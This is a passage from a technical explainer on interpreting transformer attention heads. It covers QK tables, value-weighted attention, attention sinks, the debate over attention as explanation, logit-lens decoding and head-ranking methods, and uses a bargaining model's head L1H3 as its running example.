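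The table leaves out several things, including layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size and multiplies its entries by learned weights before a head reads the stream. The researcher can build those weights into $W_Q$ and $W_K$, but the amount of rescaling depends on everything in the stream, some of which the table omits.

Llama models also rotate queries and keys by position, so there is a separate table for each distance between tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues give the QK matrix for this kind of model, which in the notation used here is $W_Q R_\tau W_K^{\top}$, where $R_\tau$ is the rotation for a distance of $\tau$ tokens. In their model, the interaction between some pairs of query and key parts changed a lot with distance, while for other pairs it hardly changed, so it is worth computing the table for several distances.

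The table's largest omission is the first layer's contribution. The MLP's effect on a single token is easy to approximate by passing each embedding through the MLP and adding the result, which replaces $E$ with $E+\mathrm{MLP}_0(E)$. What the first layer's heads add depends on the preceding words, so no table of token pairs can include it. Comparing the table's scores with the actual scores of the head being studied on real text measures the effect of context. If the scores agree closely, the head works mainly by word identity. Any remaining difference, after correcting for distance and normalisation, is due to context.

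### The head in GPT-2 that groups related words

Researchers have worked out such a rule for L1H5 in GPT-2 small, a head in the second layer, like L1H3. It attends from a word to others in the same category, such as from "cat" to "dog" and "horse", or from "red" to "green" and "blue", but not to repeats of the same word. When the text contains no other word in the category, the head attends to the start-of-text token.

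The researchers shuffled words from hand-picked categories into lists and marked which words each word should attend to. They scored every head in the model by the average of $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the attention that falls on the marked words, so a perfect head would score 0. L1H5 clearly scored best. They then replaced the output of each component below L1H5 with its average and scored the head again. Its score depended on the token embeddings and the first MLP, and hardly at all on the position embeddings or the first layer's attention.

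This justified using $E+\mathrm{MLP}_0(E)$ to compute the table of token pairs. The highest-scoring tokens in the row for "red" were forms of "green", "blue", "yellow" and "white", but not of "red" itself. The researchers also clustered about 3,000 common English tokens by their scores, and most of the groups made intuitive sense.

It is less obvious how a head can favour similar words but not identical ones, because a vector resembles nothing more than itself. The researchers split the QK matrix into a symmetric part, $(W_{QK}+W_{QK}^{\top})/2$, and an antisymmetric remainder. The remainder always contributes zero when a word reads itself, and the symmetric part alone reproduced the pattern. A symmetric matrix scores two vectors $x$ and $y$ along a set of directions $p_i$, each with a weight $\lambda_i$, its eigenvalue:

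$$\mathrm{score}(x,y)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,(p_i\cdot x)(p_i\cdot y)$$

When $x$ and $y$ are the same word, each product is a square and cannot be negative, so only negative eigenvalues can lower the score.

In a made-up example with two directions, the first stands for "animal" and has eigenvalue 2, and the second distinguishes one animal from another and has eigenvalue −1. Let "cat" be (1, 1) and "dog" be (1, −1). The score from "cat" to "dog" is 2 + 1 = 3, while the score from "cat" to another "cat" is 2 − 1 = 1. A word with no component in either direction scores 0.

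To test the explanation, the researchers multiplied all the negative eigenvalues by a common factor and computed the table again. When the factor was 0 or negative, words scored higher with their own copies, and the categories remained. In the made-up example, a factor of 0 makes both scores 2.

The algebra guarantees that removing negative eigenvalues cannot lower a word's score with itself, so the informative result is that the categories survived. The researchers also report that 33 of 64 eigenvalues were negative, about as many as a random matrix would have. The first layer's heads may matter more to L1H5 in ordinary sentences than in shuffled word lists, which give them little meaningful context to pass on.

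Even so, the case shows that a second-layer head can select a sensible class of words using little more than their identity. The selection also depends on the word the head attends from. L1H5 attends to "dog" from "cat", but not from "red". If L1H3 worked like this, it might attend to "sell" only from other words about trade.

### Inferring a head's function automatically

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended this kind of analysis to all the heads of six models. Their method, MAPS, uses each head's OV matrix to build a table of how strongly reading one token promotes every other token in the output. It then checks the table against 20 known relations, such as country to capital. A head counts as implementing a relation if it ranks the right answer near the top for at least 15 percent of the test pairs.

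The predictions are fairly accurate. Elhelo and Geva compared them with the outputs of heads in Llama-3.1 8B on short prompts, and the correlation was above 0.6 for 16 of the 19 relations they list. It was 0.95 for copying names, but only 0.36 for finding a word's last letter. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads that MAPS had linked to capitals reduced accuracy on capitals from 0.97 to 0, while removing random heads reduced it only to 0.95.

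To find functions beyond the 20 relations, the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe the strongest entries in each head's table, for every head in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. GPT-4o found a pattern in 62 percent of these 2,224 heads. In 80 percent of the cases that people checked, it was right about whether there was a pattern.

MAPS is of limited use for L1H3. In the early layers, GPT-4o found a pattern in only 20 to 60 percent of heads, perhaps because these heads write general features for later layers rather than anything close to an output word. The method also misses functions that pairs of single tokens cannot express, such as those involving idioms or positions. It does not analyse the QK matrix either, so it could suggest what L1H3 writes after reading "sell", but not whether the head attends to "sell".

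### A test with one word in two senses

The charger dialogue uses "give" in two senses, in "I'll give it a try" and "I'll give you $8", but equal attention to both would not show that L1H3 responds to the word rather than the offer. The words that settle the sense come after "give", so the head's key at "give" cannot contain information about them, and even a head that responded to offers might attend equally to both. "Charge two devices" in the listing has the same problem, and the dialogue never uses "charge" for a price.

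"Go" is more suitable, because the deciding words precede it both in "on the go" and in "as low as I can go". Those phrases differ in too many other ways, though. It is better to write pairs of sentences that differ in one early word, and to measure the score from the last word to the verb. The three readings of L1H3 then predict different results:

| Sentence pair | Word identity | Topic | Bargaining act |
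|---|---|---|---|
| "A smile / discount is all I can *give* now" | Equal | Higher with "discount" | Higher with "discount" |
| "This cable / seller will *charge* more" | Equal | Higher with "seller" | Equal, since neither is an offer |
| "Eight dollars is what tourists / I will *pay* now" | Equal | Equal | Higher with "I" |

The researcher should use the scores from before the softmax, because "discount" could take attention away from "give" without changing how well "give" matches the query. If both sentences split into the same number of tokens, the researcher can also combine the query from one sentence with the key from the other to see whether a difference comes from the verb or from the word attending to it.

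Any change to an earlier word will alter the stream a little, so the scores are unlikely to be exactly equal. Replacing "smile" with "song" shows how large a difference to expect when the sense stays the same. Each row also needs many pairs with different verbs, because a single pair could differ for an unrelated reason, such as a general response to "I".

If the scores were equal in all three rows, L1H3 would be detecting certain words, and the claim that it attends to the language of negotiation would be true only in that narrow sense. A difference in the first two rows alone would suggest that the head responds to commercial topics. Only a difference in the first and third rows, but not the second, would support the idea that the head represents bargaining moves.

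Nobody has reported running this test on L1H3. Roughly equal scores in all three rows seem most likely, judging by L1H5 in GPT-2 and the head that matches "is" with "it".

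## Why a large attention weight may have little effect

The heat maps in AgreeMate show how much attention L1H3 gives to "sell" or "offer", but not how much those words contribute to the head's output. Each token's contribution is its attention weight times its value vector after the output projection. If that projected vector is very short, even a token with a large weight adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

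Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to a token whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 to a token whose vector has length 2. Their contributions to the head's output have lengths 0.06 and 0.20. A heat map of the attention weights would show the first token six times as strongly, although the second contributes more than three times as much.

### Weighting attention by the value vectors

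Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each contribution instead of the weight alone. For a reading token $i$ and a source token $j$, the measure is

$$\lVert a_{ij}\,f(x_j)\rVert = a_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert, \qquad f(x)=(xW_V+b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the head's input at token $j$, and $b_V$ is a constant vector that BERT adds to every value. Llama models have no such constant, so $f(x)$ is the input multiplied by the OV matrix.

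Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Each passage had two paragraphs, each followed by a separator token. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads give these separators very large weights, and that changing the weights hardly affects the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this is because separators that received more attention tended to have shorter transformed vectors (the rank correlation was −0.69), so their contributions were generally small.

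For ordinary words, the correlation between weight and vector length was only −0.06, so larger weights were not systematically offset by shorter vectors. Within a head, vector lengths typically varied by about 22 percent around the average, although in the most variable head the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. If BERT is representative, a large difference in weight between two ordinary verbs usually means that their contributions differ too, but a small difference may not.

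Word frequency also matters. In BERT, common words had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector length. Attention weights had almost no correlation with frequency rank (0.06). If Llama models behave similarly, when a head gives equal attention to "give" and "haggle", "give" may contribute much less to the head's output.

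The measure captures only the size of a contribution. Two long vectors pointing in opposite directions cancel each other out, and a long vector may have no effect on later layers. Still, in a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched source words to their translations more accurately using the contributions than using the weights.

### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an attention sink. In decoder models such as Llama, the sink is usually the first token. A common explanation, which the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) discusses, is that each row of a head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. The head can still have little effect by giving one token a high score by default and adding almost nothing from that token to its output.

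*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by training models from scratch. In a small Llama-style model with softmax attention, a sink appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. Sigmoid attention turns each score into a weight independently of the others, so all the weights can be close to zero at once. No sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters trained with sigmoid attention.

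In LLaMA3-8B, the first token acts as an attention sink. From an early layer onwards, its residual stream vector has a much larger norm than those of other tokens, but its key and value vectors have much smaller norms. The token receives so much attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as most queries. Because its value vector is small, it contributes little to the head's output despite the large attention weight.

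Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of the head's attention on average in texts of 64 tokens. By this criterion, 99.02 percent of heads in the base version of LLaMA3-8B had a sink, as did 98.85 percent in the chat version. The share in the base model was still 91 percent when the input was random tokens. It fell to zero when the input was one token repeated, since every position then looks the same as the first.

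The evidence on early layers, which include L1H3, is mixed. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token is low in the initial layers and rises suddenly around layer 2, together with the length of the first token's stream. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the extreme values in the stream emerge within a single layer rather than gradually. *Surgery* (2026) gives the first head of the first layer in Llama3-8B-Instruct as an example of a weak sink.

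However, such heads must be rare in LLaMA3-8B. Only about ten of its 1,024 heads can have missed the 0.3 criterion on a typical text, so most of the 64 heads in its first two layers must have met it. L1H3 belongs to a smaller model of the same generation, so it could well have a strong sink too.

The first token may not be the only sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that two tokens in DeepSeek-14B's chat template, which marks whose turn it is to speak, behave like ordinary tokens until layer 22. After that they resemble the first token, with short key and value vectors. The paper also reports that such secondary sinks are weak or absent in small base models. Excluding only the first token might therefore leave other sinks in the count for a head in a late layer of a chat model.

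When a head has a sink, a small weight on another token can also matter more than it appears to. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.90 to a first token whose transformed vector has length 0.05, and 0.08 to "sell", whose transformed vector has length 1.5. Their contributions have lengths 0.045 and 0.12, so "sell" would supply most of the head's output even though it would be barely visible on a heat map.

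Value-weighting also lets a researcher calculate the attention share for a word list without deciding whether to exclude the first token or any other sink. The researcher keeps every token and replaces each weight $a_{ij}$ in the share with $a_{ij}\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$, so a sink counts for less when its vector is short. In the earlier example, the nearly idle head's share for "sell" was 0.02 with the first token included and 0.67 without it. If the first token's vector has length 0.05 and all the others have length 1, the value-weighted share is 0.25.

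### Mixed information at each position

Even an exact list of contributions would refer to positions, and after the first layer these also hold information from earlier words. In the buyer's question "Would you sell this to me for $4?", L1H3 may take from the position of "sell" the information that somebody is making a request. The first layer can also copy information about "sell" to the positions of "this", "for" or "4", so a later head could use the verb without attending to its position.

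This mixing increases with depth. A head in layer 20 reads positions that 20 layers of attention have already updated, but the position of "sell" probably still holds mostly information about that word when L1H3 reads it.

### The debate over attention as explanation

When researchers began to doubt that attention could explain a model's predictions, they suspected mixing as one of the causes. They worked mainly with recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and update a state at each step. These were usually bidirectional LSTMs, which read the text in both directions, so the state at each word can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the states, and the prediction depends on that average.

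Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance if they explain a prediction. They compared the weights with gradients (how much the output changes with a small change to a word's input) and with the effect of leaving a word out. The tasks included classifying film reviews and medical notes, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

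Attention weights agreed only modestly with gradients, with an average Kendall correlation between 0.08 and 0.47 depending on the dataset and class. A correlation of 0.4 means that the two measures put about 70 percent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. Correlations between attention weights and the effect of leaving words out were similar, between 0.05 and 0.44. But when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected that the difference arose because the LSTM mixes information across words.

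"Attention is not Explanation" also tested changing the attention weights while keeping the model's hidden states fixed. In one negative film review, the word "waste" received much of the attention. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. A search found weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same output, a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. For many texts, the search found weights that gave nearly the same prediction despite being almost as different from the originals as the distance measure allows. The main exception was notes about patients whom the model classified as diabetic. A few words probably decide those cases, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

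Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether the weights identify which inputs to the attention layer matter, regardless of which words those inputs represent. They trained classifiers on reviews and on questions from Yahoo Answers, set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

In the main models tested, the final attention layer weighs whole sentences. Removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the model's decision in only about 9 to 14 percent of texts. Removing a random sentence changed it even less often (1.8 percent of texts on one dataset, compared with 9.2 percent for the highest-weighted sentence). The effect may be small partly because several sentences in a text can each be enough to identify its topic, as in a question about sport.

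They then removed items one after another until the decision changed. Removing them in order of attention usually changed the decision sooner than a random order did, but often later than an order based on gradients. In every model with a context-mixing encoder, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was. Mixing seemed to matter here too, since decisions changed sooner when each state could include only neighbouring words, and sooner still when it held a single word. With single words, attention identified the important items about as well as gradients did.

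Later accounts sometimes make these results sound worse for attention than they were. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) write that Serrano and Smith found a weak correlation between attention and gradients, and that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused catastrophic failures. The weak correlation is Jain and Wallace's result. When Serrano and Smith compared the item with the highest attention weight to a random one, the highest-weighted item had the larger effect in the vast majority of cases. In most of the exceptions, the two items had nearly equal weights and differed little in effect. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

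Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the altered weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that two different sets of weights can both be informative, because attention may provide "an explanation; not the explanation".

"Attention is not not Explanation" first checked whether the tasks needed attention, by training models whose attention weights were always equal. For classifying news articles, the F1 score barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the weights on that task could show little about whether attention explains predictions. For identifying diabetes from medical records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

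They then trained complete models to imitate the original model's predictions with attention weights as different from the original's as possible. This was harder than changing the weights text by text, but it worked to a considerable extent. On film reviews, the imitating model reached an F1 score of 0.906, and its attention was at a distance of 0.405 from the original (the maximum is about 0.69).

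Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the original weights were nonetheless more meaningful by giving fixed weights to a simple network that processes each word without context. On film reviews, the network scored 0.905 with the LSTM's original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the weights of an imitating model. The result was similar for two of the other three tasks, but in classifying anaemia the imitating model's weights were as useful as the original ones. On the whole, the original weights contained some information about which words matter, even though other weights could support the same predictions.

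Two later studies support the idea that mixing explains much of the disagreement. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) trained the recurrent model to predict masked words in addition to its main task, which plausibly encourages each state to retain its own word. Shuffling the attention weights then lowered the score on newsgroup posts by 66 points, compared with 14 in the ordinary model. The effect was much smaller on other datasets and slightly reversed on one.

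*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) compared attention weights with how much information each hidden state carried about the output. For an LSTM with additive attention, which computes scores with a small neural network, the two rankings were consistently positively correlated. Because the comparison measured information in states rather than words, attention can identify the informative positions and still be a poor guide to the informative words. When several weights were nearly equal, their order was uninformative.

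### Applying the results to transformers

The correlations and removal rates come from recurrent classifiers, so we cannot use them to judge how reliable L1H3's weights are. In those classifiers, everything the output layer receives has passed through one attention layer. L1H3 is one of 672 heads in Llama-3.2-3B, and the residual stream carries information past it, so there is even less reason to treat its weights alone as an explanation of an output.

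The arguments from mixing and redundancy also apply to transformers. In a causal model, though, a position can take in only earlier words, and by the second layer, where L1H3 is, it has done so only once. L1H3 may therefore be more comparable to the networks that processed each word separately than to the LSTMs. If so, attention to the position of "sell" is reasonably good evidence of attention to the word "sell". This would not be true for a head near the top of the model.

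A transformer that generates text also requires a different measure of effect. Serrano and Smith warned that in language modelling almost any change might alter the most likely word, so checking whether that word changes is too crude a test. For bargaining agents, it would be better to measure how the probabilities of different prices change.

The result that different weights can give the same output carries over exactly, because it follows from the algebra of a head. If three tokens have one-dimensional values of 0, 1 and 2, then attending only to the middle one gives 1, and so does splitting attention equally between the outer two. In general, let $a$ be the row of weights for one reading token, and let $T$ have one row $f(x_j)$ for each token it can read. The head's output is $aT$. If a non-zero row of changes $z$ satisfies $zT=0$ and its entries sum to 0, then $a+z$ gives the same output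 and its entries still sum to 1. Softmax weights are all positive, so they stay positive if the changes are small enough.

When a head can attend to at least two more tokens than its value vectors have entries, some changes to its attention weights must leave its output unchanged. In Llama-3.2-3B, value vectors have 128 entries, so this applies from the 130th token onwards. The charger listing and dialogue are probably longer than that. Near the end of the text, infinitely many rows of weights would leave L1H3's output unchanged, although its query and key matrices might be unable to produce most of them.

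### The case for efficient attention

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that this does not show that attention has no explanatory value. They remove the part of each row that has no effect on the head's output by projecting the row onto the space perpendicular to all the harmless changes $z$, and they call the result efficient attention. The projected row still adds up to 1 and gives the same output. Two rows that produce the same output from the same values have the same efficient row, so any change to efficient attention changes the head's output.

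That part of the argument is sound. They also claim that efficient weights are never negative and so form a probability distribution, like ordinary attention, which would make them easy to interpret. A small counterexample shows that this is wrong. Take three tokens with values of 0, 1 and 10:

| | Value 0 | Value 1 | Value 10 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
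| Contribution | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Efficient weight | 0.55 | 0.49 | −0.04 | 0.11 |

The example also shows that efficient attention does not measure where the output came from. The last token supplied 0.10 of the 0.11, yet its efficient weight is slightly negative. The contributions themselves are more useful for that.

Naim and Asher ran their experiments on the same kind of recurrent classifier used in 2019, though they expect similar results for transformers. They first confirmed that raw and efficient attention give almost the same predictions, as the algebra requires. To show that efficient attention has a causal role, they replaced each attention matrix $A$ with $1-A$, projected the result, and found that the predictions changed. But in a text of $n$ words, the weights in each row of $1-A$ sum to $n-1$ instead of 1. Unless they rescaled the rows, which they do not mention,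 the predictions may have changed because the attention output became much larger, not because it drew on different words.

Efficient attention therefore offers little support for raw heat maps. Calculating it requires the value vectors, which the heat maps leave out, and the resulting weights can be very different from the original ones. Naim and Asher found that the efficient weights were fairly uniform in their classifiers, so the strong colours on a few words could largely disappear. The method also ties the weights only to the output of one attention layer, and later layers in a transformer can still turn different head outputs into the same prediction.

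### Plausible and faithful explanations

Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed much of the dispute to different ideas of what an explanation should do. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person, and faithful if it correctly describes how the model arrived at its output. Jain and Wallace were testing for faithfulness. A heat map can fail that test and still be plausible, like the reasons people give to rationalise a decision afterwards.

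A head that gives large weights to "sell", "pay" and "offer" is a plausible explanation of a bargaining model because many people would underline the same words. But this plausibility is weak evidence if the researcher found the head by searching hundreds of heads for meaningful patterns.

The explanation is faithful only if several links hold between the verb and the price the agent offers. The value-weighted share shows whether much of L1H3's output comes from the verb positions. Changing the words before a verb while keeping the verb shows how much of the transformed vector at that position comes from context. Finally, a researcher can test whether later layers use L1H3's output by removing or replacing it.

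Chatterjee and colleagues tested none of these links, so L1H3 could be important to the bargaining or almost irrelevant. The head could even attend mostly to verbs while dollar signs contribute more to its output. A map of contributions would then be more faithful than the original heat map, though it would look less sensible to a reader.

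## Reading what a head writes

The length of a head's contribution shows how much the head adds to the residual stream, but not which words it pushes the model towards. To find those words, researchers usually decode the head's output with the matrix that the model uses to make its predictions.

This output vocabulary matrix, or unembedding matrix, holds one vector $u_y$ for every token $y$ in the vocabulary. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the residual stream with each of these vectors. The results are the tokens' scores, called logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. Since the final stream is a sum that includes every head's output, one can take the same dot product with a single head's output:

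$$s_y=h_i\cdot u_y,\qquad h_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

Here $h_i$ is the head's output at reading token $i$, the sum of the contributions that Kobayashi and colleagues measured. Suppose the stream had only two entries and a head wrote (0.5, 2). If the output vectors were (0, 1) for "city", (1, 0.2) for "Tokyo" and (−1, 0) for "the", the scores would be 2, 0.9 and −0.5, so "city" would rank first. Listing the highest-scoring tokens this way is called the logit lens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 for the whole residual stream, and it works the same way for one head.

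Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", the top tokens for head 25 in layer 16 are forms of "cities" and "towns". After "The company that produces Mini E is", the same head's top tokens are forms of "companies" and "firms". Elhelo and Geva's tables, which are computed from the weights alone, could not show this change because it depends on the head's input for each prompt.

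### Where the decoding fails

The logit lens treats a head's output as if it went straight to the final matrix, but every later layer can act on it first. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, distinguish three sources of error. The mildest is the normalisation before the final matrix. It rescales the stream by about the same factor for all heads at a given token, so it hardly affects their ranking. Second, later heads can amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote. Third, an MLP can turn a vector that resembles no word into one that strongly favours a particular word, and the logit lens would miss this.

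The last two errors tend to grow with the number of layers above the head. In Yang and colleagues' tables, heads from the middle layers upwards often decode to several words with a common meaning, but some of the earliest heads do not. On a prompt asking for a synonym, the tokens for head 30 in layer 0 include "Stuart", "equiv" and "Oaks". Anyone who knows the task will notice "equiv" and may overlook the rest.

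A learned translator is meant to correct for the later layers. In the tuned lens, which decodes the whole stream, researchers train a matrix and an offset for each layer so that the decoded stream predicts the same next tokens as the full model. Sakarvadia (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Language Models*, developed Attention Lens to do something similar for single heads. She had been decoding heads of GPT-2 models on questions that refer to something without naming it, and wanted a more faithful reading than the model's own matrix gave. Attention Lens learns a separate transformation from outputs to vocabulary tokens for each head, which takes a lot of compute for a large model with hundreds of heads.

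A linear translator can account for some of what later heads do, but not for what the MLPs do. Gema and colleagues applied one such translator, a tuned lens, to heads of Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 62 layers. The high-scoring heads stayed mostly between layers 35 and 60, and the tuned lens revealed only two new ones, both in layer 11.

Training also creates a problem, because a translator may learn that certain outputs tend to occur before certain words even if the rest of the model doesn't use the connection. Sakarvadia says it is unclear whether trained probes in general show correlations or causes, and suggests checking them by editing the activations and watching how the model behaves.

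### Heads that name the task

Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to study why a model's accuracy depends so much on how a prompt is phrased. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, could be four times as accurate at finding antonyms with one prompt as with another. They studied 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, translating a word into French or putting a verb into the past tense. Some prompts gave an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") and others gave only examples ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:").

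For each task, they wrote a list of words that describe it, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. They then decoded each head's output at the last token of each prompt and checked whether any of the top ten tokens was on the list. A head counted as a lexical task head for a prompt style if this was true for at least 10 percent of the prompts in that style.

This rule is lenient because a head can fail on nine prompts out of ten and still qualify. With 20 words on the list and a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, ten random tokens would include a listed word about 0.15 percent of the time, so chance alone would rarely qualify a head. But a head's top tokens aren't random. A head that wrote "next" after every text would qualify for the task of naming the next item in a sequence without representing that task. The choice of words seems to matter less, since Yang and colleagues found a comparable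 set of heads when they had three commercial language models write the lists instead.

On prompts that the model answered correctly, an average of 73 percent of a task's lexical heads were the same for instructions and examples. This overlap helps to rule out the possibility that heads write words like "city" only by copying them from the instruction, which usually names the task. Some heads probably do copy. On "The antonym of push is", two late heads decode to forms of "ant", apparently the first piece of "antonym". But the prompt "Korea: Seoul; Japan:" contains only names and punctuation, and head 25 in layer 16 still writes "cities" and "towns".

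To test whether these outputs affect the answer, Yang and colleagues used activation patching. They averaged each lexical head's output over many prompts for a task, so that the average would carry information about the task but not about any particular answer. They then multiplied the average by a constant and inserted it into prompts such as "Japan:", which give no task. The model answered more of these prompts correctly, recovering between 10 and 90 percent of its performance, depending on the task. Averages taken from instructions worked about as well as those taken from examples.

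In the control, the same heads received averages from a related task, such as currencies instead of capitals, and the effect on the original task was much weaker. So the improvement depended on what the heads wrote, not just on disturbing them. The control also partly addresses the objection to the lenient rule, because a head that wrote the same thing for every task could not have caused the difference.

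The multiplying constant can make the heads' outputs larger than they normally are. In a further experiment, the researchers amplified heads that write "Python" while the model was completing JavaScript code. In their published example, the model still wrote JavaScript at a factor of 1, wrote Python inside JavaScript comments at 6, and only repeated the word "Python" at 10. At a moderate factor, 90 percent of the completions were in Python. Results like these show what the heads can do when amplified, which may be more than they do in ordinary use.

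Some evidence also comes from ordinary use. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and the heads' outputs were larger on average. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number or strength of these heads as more examples were added to the prompt. Misleading examples had the opposite effect. When a prompt about products and their makers included "Hwasong-6: North Korea", the heads for "company" weakened, those for "country" strengthened, and the model gave "America" instead of "Dodge" as the maker of the Bluesmobile.

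Lexical task heads seem to work mostly through retrieval heads, whose outputs decode to the answer itself, such as "Tokyo". When Yang and colleagues amplified the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads had the right answer among their top tokens.

They also compared the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with their base models. The base models already had lexical task heads, in largely the same positions and with comparable effects when patched, but had fewer of them for most tasks. Instruction training may have created some new heads, or it may have made existing heads name the task a little more often, which could lift them over the 10 percent threshold. Either way, many of these heads come from pretraining, which makes a pretraining origin for a negotiation head more plausible. However, most of the clear examples are in layer 13 or above, far from L1H3.

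### Ranking heads by a set of concept words

The logit lens decodes one output at a time, and its top tokens are often near-duplicates, such as "city", "City" and "cities". Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, look instead for a small set of words that together account for a head's outputs on many texts. They put the outputs in a matrix $H$, with one row per text, and approximate it as

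$$H\approx W D$$

The rows of $D$ are the output vectors $u_y$ of vocabulary tokens, and $W$ holds their weights in each text. Only a few tokens may have non-zero weights. To choose them, the method proceeds in steps:

1. Find the token whose vector best matches the outputs over all the texts.
2. Compute the weights of all tokens chosen so far that reconstruct the outputs with the smallest squared error.
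3. Subtract the reconstruction, and repeat with what is left.

The first step, applied to a single text, is essentially the logit lens. The method then subtracts what the words already found explain, so later steps find words that add something new. On trivia questions, the first five words for one head in Mistral-7B were "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". For another head, they were "9", "1", "3", "7" and "five".

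Basile and colleagues rank heads for a concept using a list of words, such as the names of countries. A head's score is the share of the variation in its outputs that these words alone can reconstruct, usually in 50 steps. The score ignores the direction of the effect, so a head that consistently lowers the scores of country names can rank as high as one that raises them.

One test of the ranking reversed the sign of the selected heads' outputs while Mistral-7B answered trivia questions. Reversing eight heads, 0.8 percent of the total, made the model noticeably worse at questions whose answer is a country. Its performance on other questions declined more gradually. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. Reversing heads chosen by their average logit-lens score for country names also reduced performance, but equally on both kinds of question.

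For a less well-defined concept, they collected offensive words from Mistral's own responses and reversed the heads that ranked highest for them. A separate classifier then counted toxic responses to two sets of provoking prompts. The table gives the counts relative to the unchanged model:

| Heads reversed | *Head Pursuit* | Logit lens | Random heads (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, web prompts | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
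| 32, web prompts | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| 8, designed prompts | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 32, designed prompts | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

The logit lens did slightly better with eight heads on the designed prompts. *Head Pursuit* did better in the other three cases, but by a large margin only with 32 heads on the designed prompts. According to the *Head Pursuit* abstract, changing as few as 1 percent of heads is enough to suppress or strengthen a concept. That fits the country questions, but halving toxic responses took about 3 percent. Reversing a head is also a stronger intervention than removing it, because a reversed head pushes in the opposite direction.

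### Measuring support for a particular answer

Neither the logit lens nor *Head Pursuit* shows which part of the text a head's output came from. Logit-Contribution Scoring, the method of Gema and colleagues, splits the output by source token. For the correct answer $y$, the contribution of source token $j$ is

$$\phi_{ij}=a_{ij}\,f(x_j)\cdot u_y$$

The method combines where the head attends with what it writes. It adds up the contributions from a relevant passage and subtracts the average contribution from an equally long stretch of other text.

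Gema and colleagues designed the method for questions that a model cannot answer by matching words, because the question and passage, or the passage and answer, are linked by meaning. They illustrate it with invented numbers for a 12-token passage in a 3,000-token text. One head gives only 0.08 of its attention to "Kiasma", the name of a museum, but this token adds 1.3 to the score of the answer, "Yuki". The whole passage adds 4.7, compared with 0.23 for an average stretch of equal length. Another head could give "Eiffel Tower" 0.30 of its attention and add nothing to the score of "Yuki". Earlier methods, which look for heads that attend to the same token the model then produces, would miss the first head.

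The researchers selected heads in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and disabled them on 800 new questions. They call this mean-ablation, but they replaced each head's query with a constant average and left its values and output matrix unchanged. The head could still write, but it could no longer choose where to look according to the current token. In Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, disabling 50 heads had these effects on ROUGE-L, a score for the overlap between the generated and the correct answer:

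| How the 50 heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None disabled | 0.401 |
| Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.000 |
| Same score, using attention weights alone | 0.148 |
| Attention to the generated token, on literal questions | 0.292 |
| Attention to the generated token, on the same kind of questions | 0.337 |

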